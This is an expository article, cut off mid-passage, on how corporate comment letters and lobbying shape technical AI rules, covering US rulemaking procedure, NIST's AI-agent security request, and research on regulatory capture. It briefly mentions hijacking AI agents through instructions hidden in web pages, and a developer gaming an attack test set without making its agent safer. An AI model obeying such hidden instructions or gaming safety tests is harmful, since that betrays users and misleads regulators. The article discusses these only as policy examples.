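# Industry comment letters, technical AI rules and vendor-driven standards

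## Comment letters, technical AI rules and the firms that write them

A comment letter is a written submission that anyone may send to a public body about a draft rule, or about questions the body asks before drafting one. In the United States, the letters usually go into a public file, called the docket, with the drafts and the agency's reasons. Companies send more of the substantial letters on artificial intelligence than any other group. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets. It excluded duplicates, unreadable files and 10,452 submissions of under two pages, four-fifths of which came from individuals. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, not including those from trade associations, which were counted separately.

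Firms write comment letters to influence the wording of rules. A legislature that passes an AI law seldom settles exactly which systems it covers, how to test them or who may do so. An agency fills in those details, and each choice costs some firms money and may bring others customers.

### From statute to final rule

In American rulemaking, Congress passes a statute that sets an aim and gives an agency the power to work out the details. The agency's rules can be as legally binding as the statute. In *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the Congressional Research Service names agencies' technical expertise as a main reason Congress delegates this power.

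Unless the statute provides otherwise, the agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), whose default method is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice includes the agency's legal authority and the terms or subject of the rule. If the rule is "significant", a White House office reviews the draft before publication. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025), significant rules include those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A rule on AI could therefore qualify by raising novel issues, even if its economic effect were smaller.

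Publication opens the comment period, which usually lasts 30 to 90 days. The agency must then review the comments, and it may change the draft. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required step.

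The text of the APA requires an agency to consider comments but doesn't mention answering them, a duty that courts added. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that courts long treated an unanswered objection as a sign of arbitrary decision-making, and that in 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described responding to "significant" comments as a procedural duty. Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long document.

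The line between comments an agency must answer and those it can ignore is hard to draw in practice. Levin gives the example of a tax regulation on conservation land, which a New York land conservancy had warned the Treasury about. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory, while another held that the comment was too general to need an answer. An agency can reject every letter it receives if it gives adequate reasons, but a precise, well-documented objection is harder to dismiss safely than a vague one. Firms with lawyers and engineers on staff are well placed to write precise objections.

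### Requests for information, and rulemaking elsewhere

An agency issues a request for information (RFI) before a draft rule or in place of one, publishing questions instead of proposed text. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, issued an RFI on the security of AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to act on its own. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) contained five groups of questions, and the public had until March 9 to reply. NIST committed to considering all relevant comments and posting them unredacted. It said only that the answers "may inform" its later evaluations and guidelines, and a firm whose advice it ignores has no final rule to challenge.

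One of the questions was which technical controls could make agents more secure, and how mature those controls are. A company that sells such a control could answer by describing its product. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies, including letters from AI developers, banks, cloud companies and sellers of security and identity software.

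An RFI may lead only to guidance, not to a binding rule. The APA does not require notice and comment for guidance, though agencies often invite comments on drafts. Guidance can still have force. Wallsten and Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They also expect government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms.

States and cities have their own procedure acts. Levin notes that the current model act for states requires agencies to explain why they rejected commenters' substantial arguments, but each state decides whether to adopt it. Colorado's rulemaking on automated decisions has stages that the federal procedure lacks. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal input until July 13, 2026, and filed draft rules on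 August 11. It asked anyone who wanted to influence a revised draft to send a letter by September 4, and accepted further comments at least until the hearing on October 26. A company could therefore try three times to change the text. Anyone could also request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of publication.

New York City makes rules faster. The process takes at least about 60 days, according to the City of New York's *Understand the Rulemaking Process*, and residents must have a chance to comment during that time. NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, expects it to take 75 to 90 days from the published proposal, and the law requires at least 30 of those days between the proposal and the public hearing.

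The European Commission also consults, but mostly under its own guidelines, because the European Union has no general counterpart to the APA. It typically posts a draft implementing measure for four weeks and takes the replies into account. EU measures must state their reasons, but the Commission has no general duty, of the kind American judges enforce, to answer each significant comment. A company that fails to persuade the Commission therefore has fewer grounds for a legal challenge.

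### What makes an AI rule technical

A technical AI rule specifies what an engineer or auditor needs to know to apply it, starting with definitions. Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and the state's attorney general sought views on a lower and a higher bar for that phrase, according to 葉 (2026) in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A high bar could leave whole classes of software outside the law.

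Other rules fix a metric or a threshold. New York City's rule on hiring tools prescribes the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the most favoured group. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. A rule may also set a test method or a format for records, or decide who may carry out an audit. Illinois's AI safety act requires an independent third-party audit every year, according to 葉. Anyone who sells audits therefore has a large financial stake in how "independent" is defined.

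A technical AI rule can set a design standard, which prescribes a method, or a performance standard, which prescribes a result. Suppose a regulator wants to stop attackers from hijacking an AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page. A design standard might require every agent to run inside its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. A performance standard might require that no more than one in a hundred attempts in a specified set of attacks succeed, and let developers choose their own defences.

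An inspector can check the virtual machine fairly easily. The performance standard lets developers adopt better defences later, but somebody has to write and update the set of attacks, and a developer may learn to pass it without making the agent much safer. Companies already take sides on such points. Wallsten and Lam record that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended virtual machines to NIST over containers, a lighter kind of isolation, because containers share the core of the host computer's operating system. The engineering argument is serious, but if a regulator required virtual machines, developers who rely on containers would have to rebuild their systems.

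### Regulated firms and compliance vendors

A regulated firm, such as an AI developer or an employer that screens job applicants with AI, must obey the rule and usually wants a narrower duty, a cheaper one or more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado for all three on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. The Chamber proposed narrowing the presumption about which tools influence a decision, asked that duties begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules, and called for a published estimate of compliance costs.

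Compliance vendors sell what other firms need to comply with rules, such as audits, monitoring software or tools that mark AI-made content. Much of this trade is called regtech, short for regulatory technology. A vendor's revenue tends to rise when a rule covers more firms or requires them to test or report more often, so it may prefer such rules. It also has a stake in which method the rule names. In the NIST docket, Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", while GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents anchored in domains. Either idea may be good security, but each would also create demand for something close to what its proposer already sells.

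These are tendencies, and a company's line of business does not determine what it will ask for. Wallsten and Lam point out that compliance costs weigh more on smaller firms, so a large developer can sometimes gain from a demanding rule that its rivals struggle to meet. A vendor whose product covers only one kind of test may want the rule to require only that kind. Many companies are also subject to rules that they sell products to help others meet. Microsoft builds AI agents that a security rule would cover, and it sells the identity and compliance software that other companies would use to meet such a rule. In a single letter, such a company can ask for a lighter duty on developers and praise a control that it supplies.

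### Capture and lock-in

Capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A letter in a docket is evidence for only some parts of this definition. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The industry may have been right, or the agency may have reached the same view independently.

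Information capture, a narrower idea that Tran and colleagues take from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, means gaining control over a rule through the amount and technical complexity of the information submitted. Officials who must deal with hundreds of pages of engineering detail, and who are legally required to answer the significant points, may come to depend on the people who wrote those pages, while groups without engineers stop taking part in the debate.

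Technical lock-in occurs when a technical approach persists because leaving it is costly, even when a better one exists. Once firms have bought software and trained auditors for one method, they have reason to defend it, whatever they thought of it at first.

A standard can lock in one company's design even if no company has captured the process that produced it. Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could dominate the agent-security docket, because the letters come from many layers of the industry with different interests. They see more danger in the standards process itself. The design NIST picks for agent identity could become the default that everyone else must build against, which would give its owner a lasting advantage. Their argument is a forecast about guidance that NIST had not yet written, and they do not claim that the harm will follow.

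### Where governments are writing AI rules in late 2026

Most federal activity consists of requests for information and guidance. In July, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines* that advisory bodies and calls for public input were serving in place of a single broad federal rule. NIST took comments until September 25 on *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft about data-centre security. It also opened a draft on measuring how much AI assistance increases what people can do, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22, 2027.

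The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with it (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". Anyone searching federal dockets therefore has to look for both terms.

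States and cities write the binding rules. California's final regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's new act both take effect on January 1, 2027, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the real start of "the compliance era" for such technology. New York City already requires bias audits, which test whether an automated hiring tool gives different results to different groups of people. At the federal level, a presidential order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws (The Markup, 2025, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*), and a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would override such laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Companies that dislike a state's draft rules can therefore write to its regulator and lobby Congress to override the law behind them.

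In the European Union, two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for much of the technical detail under the AI Act. They draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and their committees include company engineers.

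## How a comment letter acts on the people writing a rule

A company's staff have often met the officials who drafted a rule before the company sends its comment letter. After the comment period closes, the company may also lobby the White House office that reviews the final text. Researchers have studied each of these stages in American rulemaking, mostly through rules on older subjects such as pollution and banking. None of the studies concerns AI, but officials writing AI rules also know much less about the technology than companies do.

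A letter can give officials facts they lack or wording they can copy into the rule. It can also warn of a lawsuit or show that the sender has enough political strength to make trouble for the agency. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* similarly distinguishes comments that inform an agency from comments that threaten it. The same letter may do both. For example, an AI developer that sends test results showing that a proposed threshold is unworkable helps the agency and also starts to assemble evidence for court.

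### Before the draft

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traced 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from industry. Law students coded the contacts logged in the agency's dockets. Before the EPA published a draft, industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, including meetings, phone calls and letters. Another 86 written exchanges per rule came from the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups 0.7. The EPA had no duty to log these early contacts, so the record is incomplete, though conversations with former staff suggested that the gaps did not favour either side.

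Companies contact officials before a draft rule is published, partly because of the courts. If a final rule differs too much from the draft, a judge may send the agency back for another round of comments, so officials try to publish a draft that will need few changes. They also need facts from the companies. One EPA official said that staff working alone would have to turn to textbooks and would write ridiculous rules, because they did not fully understand what they were regulating. Companies also learn from the agency's requests for information that a rule is coming. Public interest groups receive no such requests and may not know that work has begun.

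Some companies also supply the text of a rule. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months leading the drafting of a complete regulation and its explanatory preamble, 300 pages in all, based on the company's own design and operating practices. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had a tremendous impact, though this is the company's own judgement. A draft like this saves officials months of work. It could also build one company's equipment and practices into a rule that its competitors must obey, and readers of the published proposal might not know where the wording came from.

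Banks were as active before regulators drafted the Volcker rule, part of the financial reform that followed the crash of 2008. The rule restricts banks from trading on their own account and from investing in hedge funds and private equity funds. Five federal agencies published logs of their meetings about it, which the law did not require. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, found that financial institutions, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 93% of the contacts between July 2010 and October 2011. Unions, advocacy groups, researchers and the rule's political sponsors had 31 contacts between them, while JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. The imbalance is very large, even though the count appears to include each organisation at a meeting separately, so one session with 27 financial institutions could add 27 to the total.

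Rivalry within the industry did little to correct it. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict rule, but they mostly asked for a narrow one because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. Large institutional investors hardly took part, although the rule's sponsors expected them to benefit from it. Companies with different products can still want the same thing from a rule, which is a reason for caution about Wallsten and Lam's view that the variety of companies writing to NIST about AI agents protects the agency from domination.

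Krawiec measured attempts to influence the regulators but left open whether they worked. Whether such attempts work is difficult to study at the pre-draft stage because, when officials talk to companies for a year before writing anything, no earlier text exists to compare with the draft. A published request for information, such as NIST's on AI agents, puts some of this early advice into a public file, though companies can still ask for meetings.

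### Facts and objections during the comment period

Industry sent 81% of the comments on the EPA's draft air-pollution rules. Public interest groups sent 4%, and sent none on more than half of the rules. On average, the comments on each rule raised 22 issues that the EPA considered significant, and the agency changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Most of the changes (83%) weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

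These figures are uncertain, partly because the EPA seldom named the commenters it was answering. Wagner and colleagues therefore assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. They also could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed on some measures, especially the number of changes that favoured public interest groups.

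The pattern may also have causes other than undue influence. Deleting a requirement is legally safer than adding one, because an addition may surprise people who had no chance to comment on it. Public interest groups may have asked for bigger changes. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that the EPA, expecting pressure, may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it could make concessions. If it did, a count of weakened requirements would overstate what industry gained from its letters.

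The figures do show that agencies rebut many objections. An official who receives a company's cost estimate can ask for the data behind it, find a better estimate or explain why the rule is worth the cost. No letter can persuade an agency to drop a requirement set by statute. A letter that supplies facts is most likely to work when the agency has some discretion and no other source for those facts.

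### The threat of a lawsuit

Because agencies must answer significant comments, a letter has some force even if officials find it unpersuasive. A company that doesn't raise an objection in its comments may lose the right to raise it later. In one case that Levin cites, a landfill operator could not argue its objections in court because it had not presented them to the EPA clearly and in time. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include every argument they might later need, even those they do not expect the agency to accept. Lower courts also require agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a draft rule, which gives a company's engineers something specific to challenge.

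The Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that a small part of a docket can be enough to put a rule on hold. The EPA had proposed a plan for 23 states to cut pollution that drifts across state borders, but after disputes in other courts it would have applied to only 12. Industry commenters had objected that a plan with fewer states would no longer be cost-effective. The Court put the plan on hold because the EPA had not given a reasoned answer to that objection. The four dissenting justices could find only one comment in a very large file that raised it, and they thought that comment ambiguous at best.

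A careful answer to a comment letter protects an agency in court better than a short one. Levin mentions a case in which a court struck down a farm-credit rule because the agency had noted that a letter cited certain statutes but had not discussed the argument. Officials who receive a detailed objection can research a full reply or change the rule's text, and a small change may be quicker. Letters probably get some of their influence this way, although readers cannot tell from a docket whether officials made a change because they agreed or because they wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

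The bargaining can continue after the final rule. The EPA revised about 70% of the air-pollution rules at least once, and most of the revisions did not go through notice and comment. Petitions or lawsuits followed at least 20 of the 90 rules. Industry alone challenged nine of these, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged the other seven. A company can gain even from a lawsuit it loses, because it may not have to pay for compliance while the case continues. Wagner and colleagues cite an estimate that court review delayed federal workplace-safety standards by an average of two years.

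### How volume produces information capture

Wendy Wagner, lead author of the air-pollution study, also developed the idea of information capture. She argues that the duty to respond prevents officials from safely skimming a 200-page technical submission, because a court may later decide that a point on page 140 was significant. The sender faces no penalty for excessive length or detail. Each new study or appendix adds to the agency's work and to the material available for a future lawsuit.

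As groups without engineers drop out, officials hear detailed arguments from only one side. Nobody points out the errors in those arguments, and nobody is likely to sue if the agency accepts them. In this account, capture requires no bribes, promises of jobs or sympathetic officials. Wagner and colleagues chose to study the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting those older kinds of influence.

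The tactic dates back to at least 1978. Wagner and colleagues quote a book on regulation from that year, in which Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam described how a company could flood an agency with more information than its staff could absorb. They wrote that if the company had to hand over a damaging fact, its best course was to bury it in irrelevant material.

The air-pollution study partly supports the argument. The more comments industry sent on a rule, the more often the EPA weakened it, with a correlation of 0.56, and the researchers saw no point at which the effect levelled off. However, a badly drafted rule would also attract more comments and need more corrections. Public interest groups were absent from half of the dockets, which also fits Wagner's account, but they may have been focusing on more important rules.

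Sending many letters does not have the same effect. Before regulators drafted the Volcker rule, a council of financial regulators received about 8,000 letters on it, and Krawiec found that 91% were copies or near-copies of one form letter from advocacy groups. Other letters from individuals averaged 86 words, and one was the single word "regulate". Letters from financial trade associations averaged about 4,000 words, with legal citations and often data. The public's letters showed anger at the banks but gave officials almost nothing they could use to define which trades to prohibit. Earlier research that *Policy Influence* reviews also suggests that form letters have less influence than sophisticated comments.

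Advocacy groups, unions and researchers sent only 14 letters about the Volcker rule, though these averaged nearly 3,500 words, close to the length of the industry's. Within each part of the financial industry, the letters made much the same arguments in different words. A regulator who read one good letter from the large banks may have learned little from the next five, but still had to check them for new points.

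A company that floods an agency with arguments also risks losing a strong one among the weak ones, because agencies may ignore buried points. Agencies can rely less on being allowed to ignore such points after *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the majority accepted an objection that the dissenters could barely find.

### White House review

After an agency has answered the comments and finished a significant rule, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) usually reviews it again before publication. OIRA is part of the White House Office of Management and Budget. Companies and other groups can ask for a meeting at this stage, and since 1993 OIRA has had to log these meetings and publish any documents it receives. OIRA cannot formally order an agency to change a rule, but it can delay one indefinitely, and agencies normally accept its suggestions.

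Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, compared the texts that agencies sent for this last review with the final rules. Outside groups had lobbied on 126 of the 1,526 rules they studied, which ran from January 2005 to June 2011. They used software to measure how much of the text differed, ignoring small changes in punctuation and formatting. Agencies had already dealt with the public comments before this review, so the comparison left out changes made in response to letters.

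Rules that drew more lobbying changed more. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with an extra 0.6 percentage points of altered text, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with an extra 2.3 points. For comparison, half of the lobbied rules changed by 11% or less. The study measured how much the rules changed but not in which direction, so it does not show whether they became weaker. Haeder and Yackee also say the association may not be causal. Companies might lobby on rules they already expect the White House to alter.

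The study's best-known result, that meetings with only public interest groups had no clear effect, rests on thin evidence. The estimated effect of those meetings was about five points of altered text, more than twice the estimate for industry, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), the researchers' own later summary, notes that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The scarcity of such cases is a firmer finding than the lack of a clear effect. In a 2011 count by an advocacy group, industry supplied 65% of the participants in OIRA meetings and public interest groups 12%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

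Two examples from Haeder and Yackee show how a request can reappear at this stage. In one, a lobbying document on a drug rule opened with a request for a later effective date for a common asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. In the other, the union of the judges who hear Social Security appeals met White House officials and left no written document, but its members had already filed comments against new limits on their discretion. The final rule turned a compulsory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot and dropped a minimum number of cases per year. The agency made those changes only after the White House meeting, not when it read the comments, although other pressures could have contributed.

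### Letters as a show of political strength

A company can also win by getting the agency to abandon a rule altogether. In *Influence by Intimidation* (2022), Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese argue that regulators can infer from a company's lobbying how far it is prepared to go. A company that has already spent heavily can credibly threaten to take its case to Congress, the White House or the courts. Officials may decide the fight is not worth having, even if they think the company is wrong about the policy.

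The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes a test of this on 69 federal agencies between 2008 and 2014. A substantial rise in business lobbying (one standard deviation) was associated with a 25% fall in the number of rules an agency proposed. When businesses had lobbied an agency heavily shortly before it published a draft, and then sent comments opposing the draft, the agency was almost certain to withdraw it. Earlier lobbying had less influence, which fits the theory, since old spending is a weak sign of what a company will do next.

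On this evidence, spending makes an opposing letter more effective, so two companies could send identical text and get very different results. It also means that studies comparing draft and final rules miss some of the largest victories, because a withdrawn rule has no final text. But the data again show only associations. Businesses may reserve their spending for rules that already have weak support in government, which an agency might have dropped anyway.

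Agencies can respond to pressure without giving in. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies facing pressure from interest groups propose more complicated rules and set shorter timetables, which she calls "procedural politicking". A short comment period leaves companies less time to commission studies and organise allies. But small organisations need longer to write a technical letter, so an agency that shortens the period to escape industry pressure may hear even less from anyone else.

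### Former officials as lobbyists

Companies and associations often hire former government officials, expecting them to know what persuades officials and whom to call. If this "revolving door" helped with comment letters, organisations that employed more former officials should see more of their wording in final rules. Dwidar and Thomas tested this in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, using 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to 86 federal agencies between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases of at least six words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule, and accounted for wording that both had copied from the draft rule.

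One study found no evidence that hiring former officials made a group's comments more successful. More than half of the 749 lobbyists in its data had worked for the federal government, but mostly in Congress or the White House. Fewer than 7% had worked for a federal agency, so the study is weaker evidence about the people who might know most about writing rules.

The method also counts a letter as successful only if its wording appears in the rule, so it misses letters that persuade an agency to delete a paragraph or to adopt a point in different words. A former official might be more useful in a private meeting before the draft, which the study did not cover. Still, the result weakens the simple claim that a company can buy influence over a rule's wording by hiring from the government.

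### AI-written letters and rules issued without comment

All of these studies use data from 2016 or earlier, before a language model could write a convincing technical letter. They cannot show how AI-written comments affect rules, but they suggest which effects to look for. When the financial regulators sorted their letters in 2010, they identified 6,550 identical copies. Krawiec later found 766 more letters that used the same form with small variations, which the regulators' method for removing duplicates had missed. A language model can vary every sentence in every letter, which makes such a campaign much harder to detect.

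Such a campaign might still achieve little, because the legal duty to respond depends on what a comment contains, not on how many people send it. Language models could matter more by making technical writing cheaper. An advocacy group could weaken information capture by using a model to check a company's calculations or prepare the kind of detailed objection that once required a law firm. But a company could strengthen it by using the same model to send ten times as much material. Outsiders would still lack the private test data that make a developer's letter valuable.

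Agencies can also use AI to group comments by subject or to draft rules and replies, which could reduce the workload on which Wagner's argument depends. But a program that grouped a precise objection with vague ones could leave the agency with the same problem the EPA had in *Ohio v. EPA*. Courts ask whether the agency gave a reasoned answer, and a fluent reply would not meet that test if it missed the commenter's point.

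The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use this exemption, where it applies, to repeal rules they consider plainly unlawful. People who want to keep such a rule have no chance to send a comment letter before the agency repeals it.

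In urgent cases an agency often puts an interim final rule into effect first and invites comments afterwards. Levin explains that some courts distrusted these late comments, because officials who already have a rule in force are less willing to reconsider it. Under one test, courts considered whether the agency had read the comments with an open mind. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2020, in a case about religious exemptions from a requirement to cover contraception. The agencies in that case had invited comments and then left the interim rule unchanged. Levin thinks the Court should have started from the duty to respond to comments. Companies therefore have reason to reach officials before they write an interim rule, when there is no docket for the public to read.

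## How far business comments change final rules

Researchers usually test whether comment letters influence a rule by comparing the draft with the final version and checking whether the changes include what commenters requested. In 1998 the political scientist Marissa Golden found little sign that businesses had undue influence, although they were the main participants, and Tran and colleagues note that other early work agreed. Early researchers had far less data than later ones.

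Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that businesses influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence on rules where they sent a larger share of the comments. This pattern could be harmless, because a rule that only businesses comment on may matter little to anyone else, so an agency may give up little by making the changes they want.

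Interest groups also seem to have less influence on rules when Congress is paying attention. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this pattern in a study of 1,444 interest group comments on 40 rules. Attention from the president made no such difference.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The oldest method has people read each letter, write down what it asks for and check whether the final rule grants it. Dwidar and Thomas used a second method, text reuse, in which software searches the wording added to the final rule for phrases from the letter. Other researchers count the letters an agency cites in the preamble, the explanation it publishes with the final rule.

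An invented example shows how each method can mislead. Suppose an agency proposes that employers test their hiring software twice a year and publish the results. Four organisations send letters. The final rule requires one test a year, adds a definition of "independent auditor" and omits the publication requirement.

| Letter | What happened inside the agency | Request granted? | Words reused | Agency cites it? |
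|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer asks for one test a year | Officials had already decided on this to save costs | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| An audit firm sends a 40-word definition of "independent auditor", copied from an accounting standard | Officials had already copied the same definition from the same standard | Yes | 40 | No |
| A software company warns that publication would expose applicants' data | The letter persuaded officials to drop publication | Yes | 0 | No |
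| A union asks for separate results for each type of job | Officials explained why they disagreed | No | 0 | Yes |

Only the software company changed the rule. A person coding requests would correctly credit it with the change, but would also wrongly credit the employer and the audit firm. Someone using the text-matching program would credit only the audit firm, and someone counting citations would credit the employer and the union.

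Hand-coding is best at detecting deletions and paraphrases, but it is slow, so samples are small. Software can compare hundreds of thousands of letters but is worse at detecting deletions, and a deleted sentence may matter more to a company than a page of copied wording. Citations show which letters officials themselves name, but officials write them after making the decision and with possible court review in mind.

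### Requests read by hand

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* tracks 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 federal rules, each with an economic effect of at least $100 million. The agencies made changes on 42% of the issues. They agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the wording but only 38% of requests for substantive changes. Legal arguments drew the longest replies but succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 29% for economic arguments, so a long reply is a poor sign that a letter worked.

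In the 12 rules Shapiro studied, agencies rejected 59% of requests to make a rule less strict and 65% of requests to make it stricter. This gap is much smaller than the one Wagner, Barnes and Peters found in the EPA's air-pollution rules. Shapiro's rules had unusually good data on costs and benefits and attracted close political attention, so they may not represent ordinary rulemaking. The percentages also count a change to clearer wording the same as an exemption worth millions of dollars.

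A study of 21 EPA rules, described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), compared 417 letters from companies and other organisations with 720 mass campaigns. The researchers checked each request on five points: who the rule covered, which substances, what outcomes it required, when it took effect, and how companies had to monitor and report. The requests in the organisations' letters matched the actual changes 42% of the time, compared with 26% for the campaigns. (The match with Shapiro's 42% is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.)

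The EPA acknowledged about four-fifths of both the letters and the campaigns, so acknowledgement alone is almost no evidence of influence. The gap in success may be partly due to what people asked for. Companies often wanted later deadlines or lighter duties, which are easier to grant than the stricter rules sought by most of the campaigns run by supporters of regulation. Describing a whole rule as weaker or stricter can also mislead, because 18 of the 21 rules in the study changed in several directions at once.

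### Wealth, expertise and copied wording

The largest of these studies concerns the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings by seven financial agencies. They matched 52,672 comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up. They measured wealth by market value for listed companies and by assets for banks, credit unions and non-profit groups.

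Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment. Banks that commented had on average more than three times the assets of banks that did not, and non-profits that commented had about eleven times the assets of those that did not. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. A lack of interest in banking rules may explain why few charities commented, but it cannot explain why large banks commented more often than small ones.

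The researchers measured how sophisticated a letter was by counting its legal citations and the terms it used from a dictionary of finance and banking. They measured its success by counting the words in phrases of ten words or more that appeared in both the letter and the final document but not in the draft. Among banks and listed companies, wealthier organisations had more of their wording reused. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and those with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer.

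More sophisticated letters also scored higher. Each legal citation was associated with about 14 extra reused words, while 100 extra technical terms were associated with only about nine, less than a single ten-word phrase.

These scores are hard to interpret because the final document includes the preamble as well as the binding text. Officials use the preamble to discuss both the letters they accepted and those they rejected, so a company can score well because the agency described its argument at length before rejecting it. Carpenter and colleagues take the reused wording in preambles as a sign that officials pay more attention to wealthier organisations' concerns, which is a more modest claim than that those organisations rewrote the law.

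The researchers also read the highest-scoring letters and found that officials had engaged seriously with them and often changed the policy. The top letter, which a law firm wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) draft rule on whistleblowers, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. Another high-scoring letter came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, which wanted limits on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments too. The SEC made the change exactly as the group suggested, so volunteers with enough expertise can evidently influence a rule. However, checking only the highest-scoring letters doesn't show how well the measure works for ordinary ones.

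Carpenter and colleagues then asked why wealthier companies did better. They used mediation analysis, which splits the link between a company's market value and its reused wording into a direct part and a part that runs through a third factor. For listed companies only, they tested campaign donations, lobbying spending, technical language and legal citations, one at a time. Technical language accounted for a large share of the link and legal citations for a smaller share. Donations and lobbying spending explained little, and their estimated effects could not be distinguished from zero.

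If this is right, rich companies do well in rulemaking mainly because they can pay for expert comment letters. Limits on campaign donations would then change little at the comment stage, and helping poorer groups write technical comments might do more. Donations could still matter earlier, when Congress writes the law or officials draft the rule.

The researchers warn that the analysis would prove causation only under assumptions they do not think are justified. A company with a lot at stake might hire better lawyers and also meet officials more often, so the meetings could explain its success. Longer letters also tend to contain more technical terms and more phrases that an agency could repeat, so the two counts may rise together even if expertise has no effect.

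Other studies disagree about whether resources matter. *Presence and influence in lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) examined more than 2,900 organisations that had lobbied on the Dodd-Frank Act and checked which ones the SEC cited in its final rules. Organisations that met the SEC or hired its former employees were more likely to be cited. Carpenter and colleagues report that Steven Rashin, who later joined their team, studied thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organisation's resources and the policy changes it obtained. Both results could be correct if resources are more reliable for getting the SEC's attention than for changing its rules.

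Ban and You's result on former employees differs from Dwidar and Thomas's finding that hiring former officials brought no benefit. This may be because Ban and You looked at people who had worked for the agency that wrote the rules. A citation may also be easier to get than a change in wording.

### Company letters at the SEC

In *Comments that Count* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Du, Huang and colleagues linked the SEC's citations of comment letters to particular changes in 25 rules on corporate governance, including executive pay and shareholders' rights. They used the language model GPT-4 and manual checks to identify 49 material changes between the draft and final rules. For each change, they recorded which of 6,621 letters the SEC cited and whether the change went the way each letter's writer wanted.

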